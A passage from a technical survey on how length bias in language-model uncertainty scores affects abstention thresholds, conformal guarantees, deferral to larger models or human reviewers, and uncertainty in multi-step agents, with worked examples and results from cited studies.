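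A judge may also make the same mistakes as the uncertainty score it is meant to test. Santilli and colleagues warn about using the same language model for both. If the model wrongly treats two different names as referring to the same person, it may group them together when computing semantic entropy and also mark the wrong name as correct. The wrong answer then gets a low uncertainty score and counts as correct, which inflates the AUROC.

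Agnimo and colleagues checked their results with a second judge. The two judges mostly agreed about short answers and about whether a model had rejected questions about things that don't exist. On long answers, the second judge found fewer hallucinations, but it ranked the answers in a similar order, so the comparison of uncertainty scores hardly changed. The disagreement still matters to an operator who wants to keep the error rate below 5%, because a threshold that meets this target under one judge might miss it under the other.

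Even human labels depend on what counts as an error. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to accept extra information unless it contradicted the reference answer or changed its meaning, and not to look anything up. Under those rules, an answer that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but gives a false population counts as correct. The labels can therefore miss errors in the extra details that make long answers riskier.

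## What a single abstention threshold does to short and long answers

An operator who sets one threshold for all answers usually checks the overall coverage and the error rate among accepted answers. Both can look acceptable while answers of one length are wrong much more often than the rest.

### Two scores with the same overall error rate

A hypothetical system has written 1,000 answers, 500 short and 500 long, with 50 wrong in each group. It withholds 200 of the 1,000. Averages are most extreme for short answers, so with an averaged score the system might withhold 150 short answers (40 of them wrong) and 50 long ones (15 wrong). With a summed score, which grows with length, the reverse might happen.

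| | Averaged score: short | Averaged score: long | Summed score: short | Summed score: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 40 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Correct answers withheld | 110 | 35 | 35 | 110 |
| Answers shown | 350 | 450 | 450 | 350 |
| Wrong answers shown | 10 | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Error rate of shown answers | 2.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% |

With either score, the system answers 80% of cases and 5.6% of the shown answers are wrong, so the two headline numbers are identical.

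With the averaged score, people who need a long answer usually get one, but about one in 13 of those answers is wrong, compared with one in 35 short answers. With the summed score, the long answers people see are less likely to be wrong, but the system withholds 30% of all long answers, including 110 of the 450 correct ones.

The choice of score also changes how long review takes. If reviewers check every withheld answer, spending one minute on a short answer and ten on a long one, they find 55 errors with either score, but the work takes about 11 hours with the averaged score and about 26 with the summed score.

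Short and long answers both start with a 10% error rate, so the three requirements for a score don't conflict here. A score without length bias could lower the error rate to about 5.6% in both groups.

### One threshold on answers of mixed length

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this example in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. They tested twelve open-weight models on questions about images, with answers ranging from a single option letter to several sentences. For each model and score, they chose the single threshold that gave the most correct decisions (wrong answers flagged and correct answers accepted) on a mixed sample of all the answer types, then applied it unchanged to every benchmark.

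The table shows the share of correct decisions. A system that never abstains makes a correct decision whenever the model is right, so the model's accuracy is a natural baseline.

| Rule | Short answers | Sentence-length | Long | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 62.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Mean token entropy | 68.5% | 66.3% | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| Highest token entropy | 70.0% | 62.3% | 58.7% | 64.9% |
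| Semantic entropy | 67.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% |

All three scores beat the baseline overall, but on sentence-length answers they did worse than never abstaining. An operator who looked only at the last column would miss this.

The benchmarks differ in more than length. Most of the short answers came from multiple-choice questions, and the sentence-length results come from a single set of 200 questions. The measure counts a missed error and a withheld correct answer the same way, so it doesn't show which became more common. The experiment shows that one threshold can work badly for a group of answers, but it doesn't isolate length as the cause.

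Setting separate thresholds for short and long answers can't fix a score that ranks long answers badly. Seifi and colleagues also calculated what share of questions a system could answer with an error rate of at most 20%, using the best threshold for each benchmark. With mean token entropy, the system could answer 47% of questions with short answers but only 8% of those with long answers. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 78% and 70%.

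### How abstention widens gaps between groups

Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when every answer is a single label. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, using five datasets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right label. In one, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

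Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. On a set of face photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

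Abstention removes the least confident predictions, so a group's accuracy falls if those predictions were correct more often than the ones that remain. If a group has 60 correct and 40 wrong predictions, and 30 of each are above the confidence threshold, abstaining on the rest lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50%.

To separate the effect of abstention from the overall trade-off, Jones and colleagues compared real classifiers with a reference. At each threshold, the reference makes the same number of correct and wrong predictions as the real classifier, but spreads them over the cases without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. In the two-length example, the reference would give short and long answers an error rate of about 5.6% each.

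Gaps shrank substantially when Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. Equal accuracy wouldn't be enough to remove length bias, because in the two-length example accuracy starts out equal and the gap comes entirely from how the score treats length. Jones and colleagues didn't define any groups by length, so their results show that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is for long answers.

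### What an average guarantee promises

Conformal methods use labeled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to false claims in generated text. Their method splits a response into claims, gives each a confidence score and removes those below a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set of responses whose claims already have true-or-false labels:

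1. For each calibration response, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true.
2. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. To allow a failure rate of α, use the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 responses and α = 0.1, this is the 90th threshold. If a new response comes from the same source as the calibration set, the threshold it requires is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. The chosen threshold is therefore strict enough at least 90% of the time. Conformal papers call this percentage "coverage", but here that word already means the share of cases answered, so we call the percentage the "success rate".

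The guarantee is an average over all responses, and longer responses usually contain more claims that could be false. If each claim that survives the filter has an independent 1% chance of being false, a response with 5 surviving claims is entirely true 95% of the time, and one with 25 is entirely true 78% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the average is 86%, so a guarantee of 85% holds overall but fails for the long responses.

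Other conformal methods limit the error rate among shown answers, which is also an average:

$$R = \sum_g w_g R_g$$

Here R_g is the error rate of group g, and w_g is the group's share of the shown answers. The overall error rate can be low even when a small group's error rate is very high. For example, if one group makes up 10% of the shown answers and has a 50% error rate, and the rest have a 1% error rate, the overall error rate is 5.9%, which meets a 6% target.

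Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that factuality for any one domain or user may differ significantly from the target. A filtered response can also meet the target by being empty. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives an example in which a 90% guarantee removed almost all of an answer about the shingles vaccine. The paper's method kept nearly the whole answer by lowering the guarantee to 63%. People who need long answers may therefore have to choose between a weak guarantee and very little text.

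### Guarantees within groups

A direct way to protect each group is to calibrate a separate threshold for it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty, using the negative log-probability of the chosen option as the uncertainty score. When the mix of groups shifted after calibration, a single global threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, group thresholds kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials.

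The share of questions the system answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the global threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, the models either abstained on every question or still slightly exceeded the limit.

Part of the cost comes from having less data per group. Even if a group's accepted calibration answers contain no errors, n of them can certify an error rate below α only if

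$$(1 - \alpha)^n \leq \delta$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With five groups and a total δ of 5%, each group gets 1%. Each then needs at least 44 error-free answers to certify an error rate below 10%, and 90 for a rate below 5%.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested whether guarantees held within groups, using generated biographies of 8,541 people in 77 overlapping groups based on attributes such as sex. Standard conformal methods met their target almost exactly overall, but missed it by up to 10 percentage points on average across groups. Methods that accounted for the groups reduced these misses.

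The contrast between overall and worst-group results was greater for confidence in individual claims. After a standard correction, Llama 2 7B's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group. Including group membership in the correction reduced the worst group's gap to about 8 points.

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped long medical answers by risk of false claims and filtered claims from them. They compared Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold with their own method, which sets a threshold for each group. In a second test, they calibrated mostly on easier questions and tested on harder ones. The table shows success rates for a target of 80%.

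| Risk of false claims | Single threshold | Group thresholds | Group thresholds, harder questions | Same, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| High | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The single threshold met its target overall but protected the riskiest answers least. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixed this while the questions stayed similar, but missed the target in every group once the questions became harder. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new questions, using features that included prompt and response length, helped in two groups but not in the high-risk group.

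Noh and colleagues' method also kept 71% of claims, compared with 6% for the single threshold. The difference can't be attributed to group thresholds alone, because the method also combines confidence scores from three models and calculates the threshold differently.

None of these studies gives a separate guarantee for short and long answers. Cherian and colleagues come closest, because the threshold in their medical experiment could vary with several features, including the number of characters in the response. They included length as a linear term, which ensures that success has no linear correlation with length but doesn't guarantee equal success at every length. For example, if equal numbers of responses with 100, 200 and 300 words had success rates of 85%, 100% and 85%, the average would be 90% and the correlation would be zero, but the shortest and longest responses would both miss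 a 90% target.

### When verbosity changes after the threshold is set

Thresholds often carry over well to new data of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets in half, set a threshold on one half and applied it to the other. The average difference between the target and actual abstention rates was below 1.2 percentage points in every setting.

A change in verbosity can break this in two ways. First, the mix of lengths can shift. If long answers rise from 50% to 80% in the two-length example, the averaged score's overall error rate rises from 5.6% to 7.0%, even though nothing has changed within either group. With the summed score, the error rate falls to 4.1%, but the system withholds 26% of answers instead of 20%.

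The same claim can get a different uncertainty score when the model adds words around it. If the score is averaged over tokens, extra predictable words lower it, so a doubtful claim that the system used to withhold can pass the same threshold.

A new model version can change both answer length and entropy per token. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, Gemma 3 12B's stories were longer after instruction tuning but had far lower entropy per token. An abstention threshold set between the two versions' average entropies per token would reject typical stories from the earlier version and accept typical stories from the tuned one.

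Asking for a more detailed answer can also reduce abstention. Seifi and colleagues gave models the same 218 questions with two instructions, one for a concise answer and one for a complete response. When the models could also reply "UNKNOWN", they did so on 17% of the questions with the concise instruction and 3% with the complete one. These figures measure the models' own decisions to abstain, not the effect of a threshold on token entropy.

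The abstention rate alone is hard to interpret after a prompt change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that merely naming the abstention reply in an instruction can raise abstention, whether or not the model follows the stated threshold.

When surprisal is summed over tokens, a token limit can make an incomplete answer look safer. An 80-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.1 nats per token scores 8. Cutting it off at 40 tokens lowers the score to about 4, so a system with an abstention threshold of 5 would withhold the full answer but give the truncated one.

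The language of a request can shift confidence scores even when answer length plays no role. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial services that return a probability for each option on a fixed list. They accepted an answer if its top probability was at least 0.9. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, they accepted answers to 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili requests and 27% of Javanese requests. For one request asking the time, the model chose the right option in all three languages, with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

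At most 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong in any language, so the main problem was that many correct answers were deferred to people. Translating the requests into English first nearly closed the gap at this threshold. Differences in token count between languages could add a length effect for generated text, but not for the fixed options Yao and colleagues used.

The clearest measurement of a threshold failing after settings change also comes from multiple-choice questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested conformal sets of answer options, which should contain the right option 90% of the time. They ran eight small models with compressed weights on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5. When they calibrated the threshold under the same settings, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time on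 average. This fell to 63.9% on average, and 50.8% in the worst case, when they calibrated under other combinations of temperature and compression.

Temperature changes the probabilities without changing their order. If two options have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.90 and 0.10. A rule that keeps every option above 0.2 would then drop the second one, even when it is right. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the size of the failure varied widely between models and datasets, and that some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead.

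None of these experiments measures how the error rate changes when a model is made more verbose and the threshold on token probabilities stays fixed. That effect is therefore inferred from the arithmetic and from these related tests.

### Tests in medicine

Among high-stakes fields, medicine has had the most direct tests of these methods. Cherian et al. and Noh et al. used long answers to medical questions in their experiments, and one of Jones et al.'s datasets contained chest X-rays.

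*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested conformal sets on multiple-choice medical questions. Overall success rates were within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. For the Qwen model with a 90% target, however, rates for individual subjects ranged from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. The lowest Arabic rate was for surgery, which had 128 questions, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The sets were also too large to be much help, as only 23% of Qwen's English sets at the same target narrowed the choice to a single option.

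These studies found uneven protection across medical subjects, patient groups and levels of risk. They didn't test whether a single threshold protects short and long medical answers unequally, so the claim that it does is an inference. They also used stored datasets, so they didn't observe how clinicians acted on the answers or what happened to patients. In Cherian and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which checked each claim against a reference answer that was often machine-written.

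## Deferring to a stronger model or a person

Deferral works only if the receiver, a stronger model or a person, gets the answer right, whereas abstention works whenever the withheld answer was wrong. An uncertainty score computed from the first model's probabilities can help find that model's mistakes, but it contains no direct information about the receiver.

### When deferral pays

The difference can be large in practice. Pishehvar and colleagues gave 250 GSM8K problems to two Gemma 3 models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. Their accuracy figures imply this breakdown:

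| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

A perfect detector of the small model's mistakes would defer 62.8% of the problems to the large model, which would solve fewer than a third of them.

Deferring a case changes the chance of a correct answer by

$$P(\text{small wrong, receiver right}) - P(\text{small right, receiver wrong})$$

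The expected gain from deferring a question is the chance that the stronger model or person answers correctly minus the chance that the small model does. Deferral is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the cost of the second answer, measured on the same scale. Suppose the small model has a 60% risk of error on an obscure date and a 30% risk on a long multiplication, while the large model's risks are 58% and 2%. Ranking by the small model's uncertainty defers the date first, which gains 2 percentage points, although deferring the multiplication would gain 28.

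Pishehvar and colleagues therefore distinguish three targets a score might predict: that the small model is wrong and the large one right, that the small model is wrong, and that the large model is right. They consider the second the fair test of a score computed from the small model alone, but the first is closer to what an operator needs. On the GSM8K problems, a detector that gave all the small model's mistakes one high score and all its correct answers one low score would have an AUROC of 1 on the second target but only 0.73 on the first. Even the first target doesn't distinguish cases where deferral would do harm, by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, from cases where it would change nothing.

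Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula that connects AUROC to the value of deferral. Take the accuracy gained by deferring the most uncertain cases instead of the same number of random ones, and average it over all deferral rates. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the result is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

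A score is less useful for deferral when it also predicts the errors of the model or person deferred to. If the small model is 60% accurate, the large model is 80% accurate, and the score's AUROC for the small model's errors (A₁) is 0.8, the average gain depends on its AUROC for the large model's errors (A₂). The gain is 5.6 percentage points when A₂ is 0.6, but only 2.4 points when A₂ is also 0.8.

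Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the first model's errors. As the scores increasingly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the gain over random deferral fell from 3.9 to −1.1 points on a set of math problems and from 3.2 to −1.8 on a set of factual questions. Deferral became worse than random even though the scores detected the first model's errors equally well. Answer length may have a similar effect, since a question that leads one model to write a long, uncertain answer is often hard for the other model too.

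### Length bias in cascades

In a cascade, a small model answers first and a deferral rule determines whether to call a larger one. Gupta and colleagues began the systematic study of such rules for models that generate text, and they identified length bias as a central problem. They adapted Chow's rule into Chow-Sum, which uses the summed score, and Chow-Average, which uses the length-normalized score. In French-to-English translation, Chow-Sum mostly deferred long translations, while Chow-Average mostly deferred short ones.

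Some preference for deferring long outputs is justified, because the small model's longer translations tended to be worse. The correlation between length and quality, measured by the automatic metric BLEURT, was −0.20 on this task and −0.58 on English-to-French. An ideal rule that deferred the translations with the most to gain also favored long outputs, but less strongly than Chow-Sum did.

Gupta and colleagues plotted the cascade's quality against the share of cases it deferred and used the area under the curve to compare deferral rules. The table shows the percentage change in this area relative to random deferral when FLAN-T5 Base deferred to FLAN-T5 Large.

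| Task | Chow-Sum | Chow-Average | Lowest token probability | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| TyDiQA, questions in Swahili | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| TyDiQA, questions in Indonesian | +7.4 | +3.9 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
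| German-to-French translation | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +3.6 |

Across all 17 datasets, Chow-Sum beat Chow-Average on nine, lost on four and tied on four. No single quantile was best everywhere either.

On TriviaQA, Chow-Sum was much worse than random at predicting whether the large model would do better, with an AUROC of 0.31. Both models answered few of the questions correctly, so Chow-Sum probably deferred many that neither could answer.

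Length bias is possible even on MNLI, which has only three labels, because FLAN-T5 generates the labels as text. Its labels averaged 1.9 tokens with a standard deviation of 1.4, so Chow-Sum may have deferred some predictions just because their labels had more tokens.

The learned rule is a small neural network that takes the sum, the average and 20 quantiles of the token log-probabilities. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it was trained to predict whether the large model was right and the small model wrong. For translation, it was trained to predict the difference in their BLEURT scores. Quantiles give the network the same number of inputs for an answer of any length. Padding the raw list of token probabilities with zeros also does this, but it worked poorly in many cases because the tenth token of one answer doesn't correspond to the tenth token of another.

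The learned rule did best or tied for best on 10 of the 17 datasets. Its AUROC for predicting whether the large model would do better was 0.86 on MNLI and 0.68 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.53 on both for Chow-Average. However, Chow-Sum beat it in all three TyDiQA languages. Those datasets had about 3,600 training examples each, compared with roughly 10,000 for most of the others, so the rule may have had too little data.

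### What later cascades changed

*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024), which four of Gupta's co-authors also worked on, went back to the length-normalized score. An adapted version of the learned rule did worse than the other baselines in its experiments, where one cascade handled many kinds of tasks. Wang and colleagues changed the small model's training to leave out tokens that both models predicted wrongly. This raised the cascade's accuracy on a set of language-understanding tasks by about two percentage points for the same amount of computation. The comparison measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the score still deferred too many short outputs.

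Bouchard compared nine deferral scores on five benchmarks, using a pool of eight newer models. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. The gains from the length-normalized score and the lowest token probability never differed by more than about 0.8 points, so the choice between them mattered less than Gupta's results would suggest. Bouchard didn't test the summed score, Chow-Sum.

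Bouchard's experiment supports training a rule on the benefit of deferral. It compared two versions of a score, both trained on vectors representing the prompt and the answer. One predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted how much the next model would improve on the current one. Switching to the second raised the cascade's gain from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 7.3 points on programming problems, but made no difference on MMLU.

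### Checking a score against question difficulty

A score can also look useful because it tracks how hard the questions are, which an operator may be able to tell without running a model. Pishehvar and colleagues found this when they tested the counting form of semantic entropy as a deferral signal, using ten samples from the small model and the answer extraction that solved the Canberra problem.

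The main arithmetic test used 96 problems that varied in the number of digits and operations. In two runs with fresh samples, semantic entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 and 0.867. A baseline that multiplied each problem's number of digits by its number of operations reached 0.839 and 0.830. A simple text-matching rule can compute this score from the question with negligible computation. The two semantic entropy runs differed by 0.037 on the same problems, so neither gap between entropy and the baseline is meaningful.

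The benchmark also left little to gain from choosing between the two models. The large model alone was right 65.6% of the time, and perfect choices would have raised that to only 67.7%.

On GSM8K, semantic entropy passed the same check. The table shows its AUROC for each target. The third target is reversed so that a higher score should mean the large model is wrong.

| Score | Small wrong, large right | Small wrong | Large wrong |
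|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.734 | 0.871 | 0.639 |
| Length-normalized score | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.490 |
| Difficulty | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.633 |

GSM8K has no difficulty labels, so Pishehvar and colleagues estimated difficulty by counting the calculation lines in the reference solutions. Semantic entropy beat this baseline, even though the baseline used information from the solutions that a working system wouldn't have. On a second sample of 150 problems, the AUROC for identifying the small model's mistakes was 0.863 for entropy and 0.621 for difficulty.

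In the last column, entropy does no better than difficulty. Entropy seems to give information about the large model mostly because the same problems are hard for both models.

When the system deferred the most uncertain 56% of problems, its accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random deferral. The system also beat the large model alone, which scored 48.4%, because it kept correct answers to some problems that the large model would have gotten wrong.

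An accuracy of 48% is surprisingly low for a 12-billion-parameter model on grade-school math. The experiment capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut some solutions off before the final line. In that case, length would have directly caused some of the errors, and the results might not hold with a higher token limit.

A third benchmark, PopQA, asks about obscure people and things. In a preliminary check, both models got 72% of the questions wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that deferral was the wrong remedy, because neither model knew the facts and looking them up would have helped more.

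### Does length explain confidence that points the wrong way?

On the arithmetic problems, the length-normalized score did worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.43 in both runs for detecting the small model's mistakes, and 0.41 and 0.38 for detecting cases where deferral would help.

Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that answer length could be the cause. Harder problems need more working, which contains many predictable connecting words. These words lower the average surprisal on the problems where the answer is least reliable. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

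Other studies support part of the mechanism. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens near the end of a response had higher log-probabilities than those near the start, which raised the average for longer responses. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured an increase of about 0.15 per ten tokens after the 20th token.

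Length probably doesn't explain everything, though. The same score was above chance on GSM8K, where the models also wrote out their working. The evidence for a reversal on the arithmetic problems is also weak. All four 95% confidence intervals include 0.5, and the four measurements, which Pishehvar and colleagues call independent, come from the same 96 problems. Recomputing the AUROC among answers of similar length would test the length explanation directly.

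### The cost of sampling before deferring

Semantic entropy needs k answers from the small model before the system can decide anything. If one large-model answer costs as much as γ small-model answers and the system defers a share r of its cases, the average cost is k + rγ. Sending everything to the large model costs γ. Deferral is therefore cheaper only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples per question from the small model and a deferral rate of 56%, deferring saves money only if the large model costs more than about 23 times as much per sample as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated the ratio at 12 from the number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to price. At that ratio, their most accurate system cost as much per question as 16.7 small-model samples, 39% more than always using the large model.

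With five samples, the AUROC for detecting the small model's mistakes was 0.865, against 0.862 with ten samples in the same test. With three samples, it fell to 0.791. At a deferral rate of 55%, the five-sample system cost 11.6 units and was right 52.0% of the time, making it cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone. A score that uses the token probabilities of a single answer needs only one sample, so at a deferral rate of 56%, the system breaks even with the large model alone if the large model costs about 2.3 times as much as the small one.

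Looking up similar past questions uses even fewer resources. Pishehvar and colleagues stored the outcomes of 150 GSM8K problems and based each new decision on the most similar ones. This used 6.8 units per question, excluding the initial work of building the collection, but its AUROC for predicting the small model's mistakes was only 0.607. The lookup's AUROC for predicting the large model's success fell from 0.908 on arithmetic to 0.518 on GSM8K, because word problems that look similar often differ in difficulty, which rarely happens with arithmetic problems.

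The cost condition assumes that deferred cases cost the same as any others, but length bias can make them more expensive. Suppose the large model's answers to deferred questions are 1.5 times as long as its average answer and cost 1.5 times as much. With five samples and half the cases deferred, deferral then saves money only if the large model costs more than 20 times as much as the small one, rather than 10. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) warns that deferring by the small model's confidence may also select long, complex prompts, which cost more for the large model to process.

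### Human reviewers and limited time

Gupta and colleagues, Pishehvar and colleagues, and Bouchard all tested deferral to another model. A human review team differs from a model mainly because it has fixed hours, so the errors it finds depend on the order of its queue. We calculated the effect of length bias on such a queue but did not measure it.

In the earlier example, a system withholds 200 of its 1,000 answers, and 55 of those 200 are wrong. With the averaged score, it withholds 150 short answers (40 wrong) and 50 long ones (15 wrong). With the summed score, it withholds 50 short answers (15 wrong) and 150 long ones (40 wrong). Suppose reviewers have five hours a day and need one minute for a short answer and ten for a long one. If the summed score puts the long answers first in the queue, the reviewers check 30 of them and find about 8 errors. If the averaged score puts the short answers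 first, they check all 150 short answers and 15 long ones, and find about 45 errors.

That doesn't make the averaged score right, since an error in a long answer may do more damage. But even a score that gave the exact risk of error would put the queue in the wrong order if review times differ. A better priority is the harm that a minute of review is likely to prevent:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{h\,(R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{reviewer}})}{t}$$

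Here h is the harm done by an error, t is the review time, and the two R's are the model's and the reviewer's risks of getting the case wrong. If reviewers make no mistakes, checking a short answer with a 10% risk for one minute catches 0.10 errors per minute on average, while checking a long one with a 40% risk for ten minutes catches 0.04. Reviewers should check the short answer first unless an error in the long one would do more than 2.5 times as much harm.

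The reviewer's own risk of error may also depend on length. Someone checking a document that takes ten minutes to read can overlook one wrong date, and deferral then helps less than you would expect from the model's uncertainty.

If a length-biased queue sends reviewers almost only long answers, they label few short ones, and the operator can't tell from their corrections how many wrong short answers reach users. Even if the system always sends the 200 highest-scoring answers, reviewers still have more to read when the model becomes wordier.

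### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next. It can defer by asking for help partway through. Scoring a whole run requires combining token probabilities into a score for each step, then combining the step scores. Length bias can enter at both stages, first through the number of tokens in a step and then through the number of steps in the run.

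*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the goal as estimating the joint uncertainty of the whole run, which the chain rule turns into a sum over steps. Adding up the steps makes sense if every step is a chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, completes 10 steps without a mistake 82% of the time and 50 steps 36% of the time. But an agent that stops to check its work takes extra steps, which raise the sum even though they lower the risk of failure.

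Other designs use the average, the most uncertain step or the last step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies when an agent should ask the user to clarify a request, compares several of these. Its "product" of step confidences is a geometric mean, so it already corrects for the number of steps. For uncertainty about the request, one option uses only the first step, presumably because an unclear request is unclear from the start. The paper reports that the way of combining steps can matter more than the uncertainty method.

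In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found the same sensitivity in five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. They scored only the tokens of each action, not the reasoning before it. The table shows how well GPT-4o mini's length-normalized confidence in its actions separated successful from failed runs on two sets of simulated customer-service tasks.

| Steps used | AUROC, retail | AUROC, telecom |
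|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Average of all | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Least confident | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Last | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Scoring a run by its least confident step worked best for retail but worst for telecom, where the runs with lower confidence were the more successful ones. The number of steps may have contributed. A longer run has more chances to include an unlikely action, so if the successful telecom runs were longer, their least confident steps would tend to have lower confidence. That wouldn't explain why the average over steps also fell below 0.5.

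Across all models and tasks, 91 of 240 AUROCs for scores based on token probabilities were below 0.5, although only 21 were clearly so given the small samples. With the best variant chosen for each model and task set, the mean AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for asking the model whether its run had succeeded, and 0.71 for comparing the actions with those of three repeat runs. Token probabilities had the most variants, so choosing the best one favored them, and their real disadvantage is probably larger. Bouchard and Chauhan computed all the scores after the runs had finished, so their results don't show whether asking for help midway would have worked.

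Timing makes deferring harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents' mistakes occur "early, confidently, and irreversibly". *Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long runs. If so, a useful warning may come after the damage. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that the riskiest steps of failed runs were spread throughout the run instead of bunched near the final answer. Those steps were also highly repetitive, so their token entropy may have been low.

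A step can also look certain only because an earlier choice settled it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open folder A or folder B, and then always edits the first file there. Once the folder is open, the entropy of the edit is zero, but across many runs the agent edits two different files equally often, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. *UProp* (2025) separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the part inherited from earlier decisions, and reports that the inherited part is important. Bouchard and Chauhan had less success with a different way of carrying uncertainty forward, as their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.43 on the customer-service tasks, against 0.53 for using only the last step. They describe their method as an adaptation of an earlier one and not a fair test of the original.

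*ReDAct* (2026) decides at every step whether to defer, and hands uncertain steps to a larger model. To choose an uncertainty signal, it used 2,411 steps from 100 simulated runs, which GPT-5.2 labeled correct or incorrect. Uncertainty about the action predicted errors better than uncertainty about the reasoning before it, so the system uses only the action's uncertainty. This also keeps long reasoning from diluting the score.

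Checking every step against one threshold recreates the worst-token problem. If 5% of harmless steps exceed the threshold, independently of one another, an agent asks for unnecessary help at least once in 40% of 10-step tasks and 92% of 50-step tasks. To keep that figure at 10% for 50-step tasks, only about one harmless step in 500 could exceed the threshold. A larger model can handle the unnecessary requests, but a person may start approving requests without reading them.

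*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) directly measured the benefit of intervening. It applied each of four kinds of correction at every step of recorded runs and let the agent continue to the end each time. Uncertainty helped identify runs that would fail but predicted only imperfectly whether a correction would help. Agreement among the four kinds of correction was moderate on which runs could be saved and almost absent on which step to correct.

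The paper's system therefore decides separately whether to intervene and at which step. It uses uncertainty for the first decision, with a threshold that limits the share of successful runs it disturbs. For the second, it uses a model trained on the measured results of past corrections. Because the limit counts runs and not steps, adding steps to every task doesn't automatically produce more false alarms. But the limit is an average over all runs, so long runs could still account for most of the disturbances.

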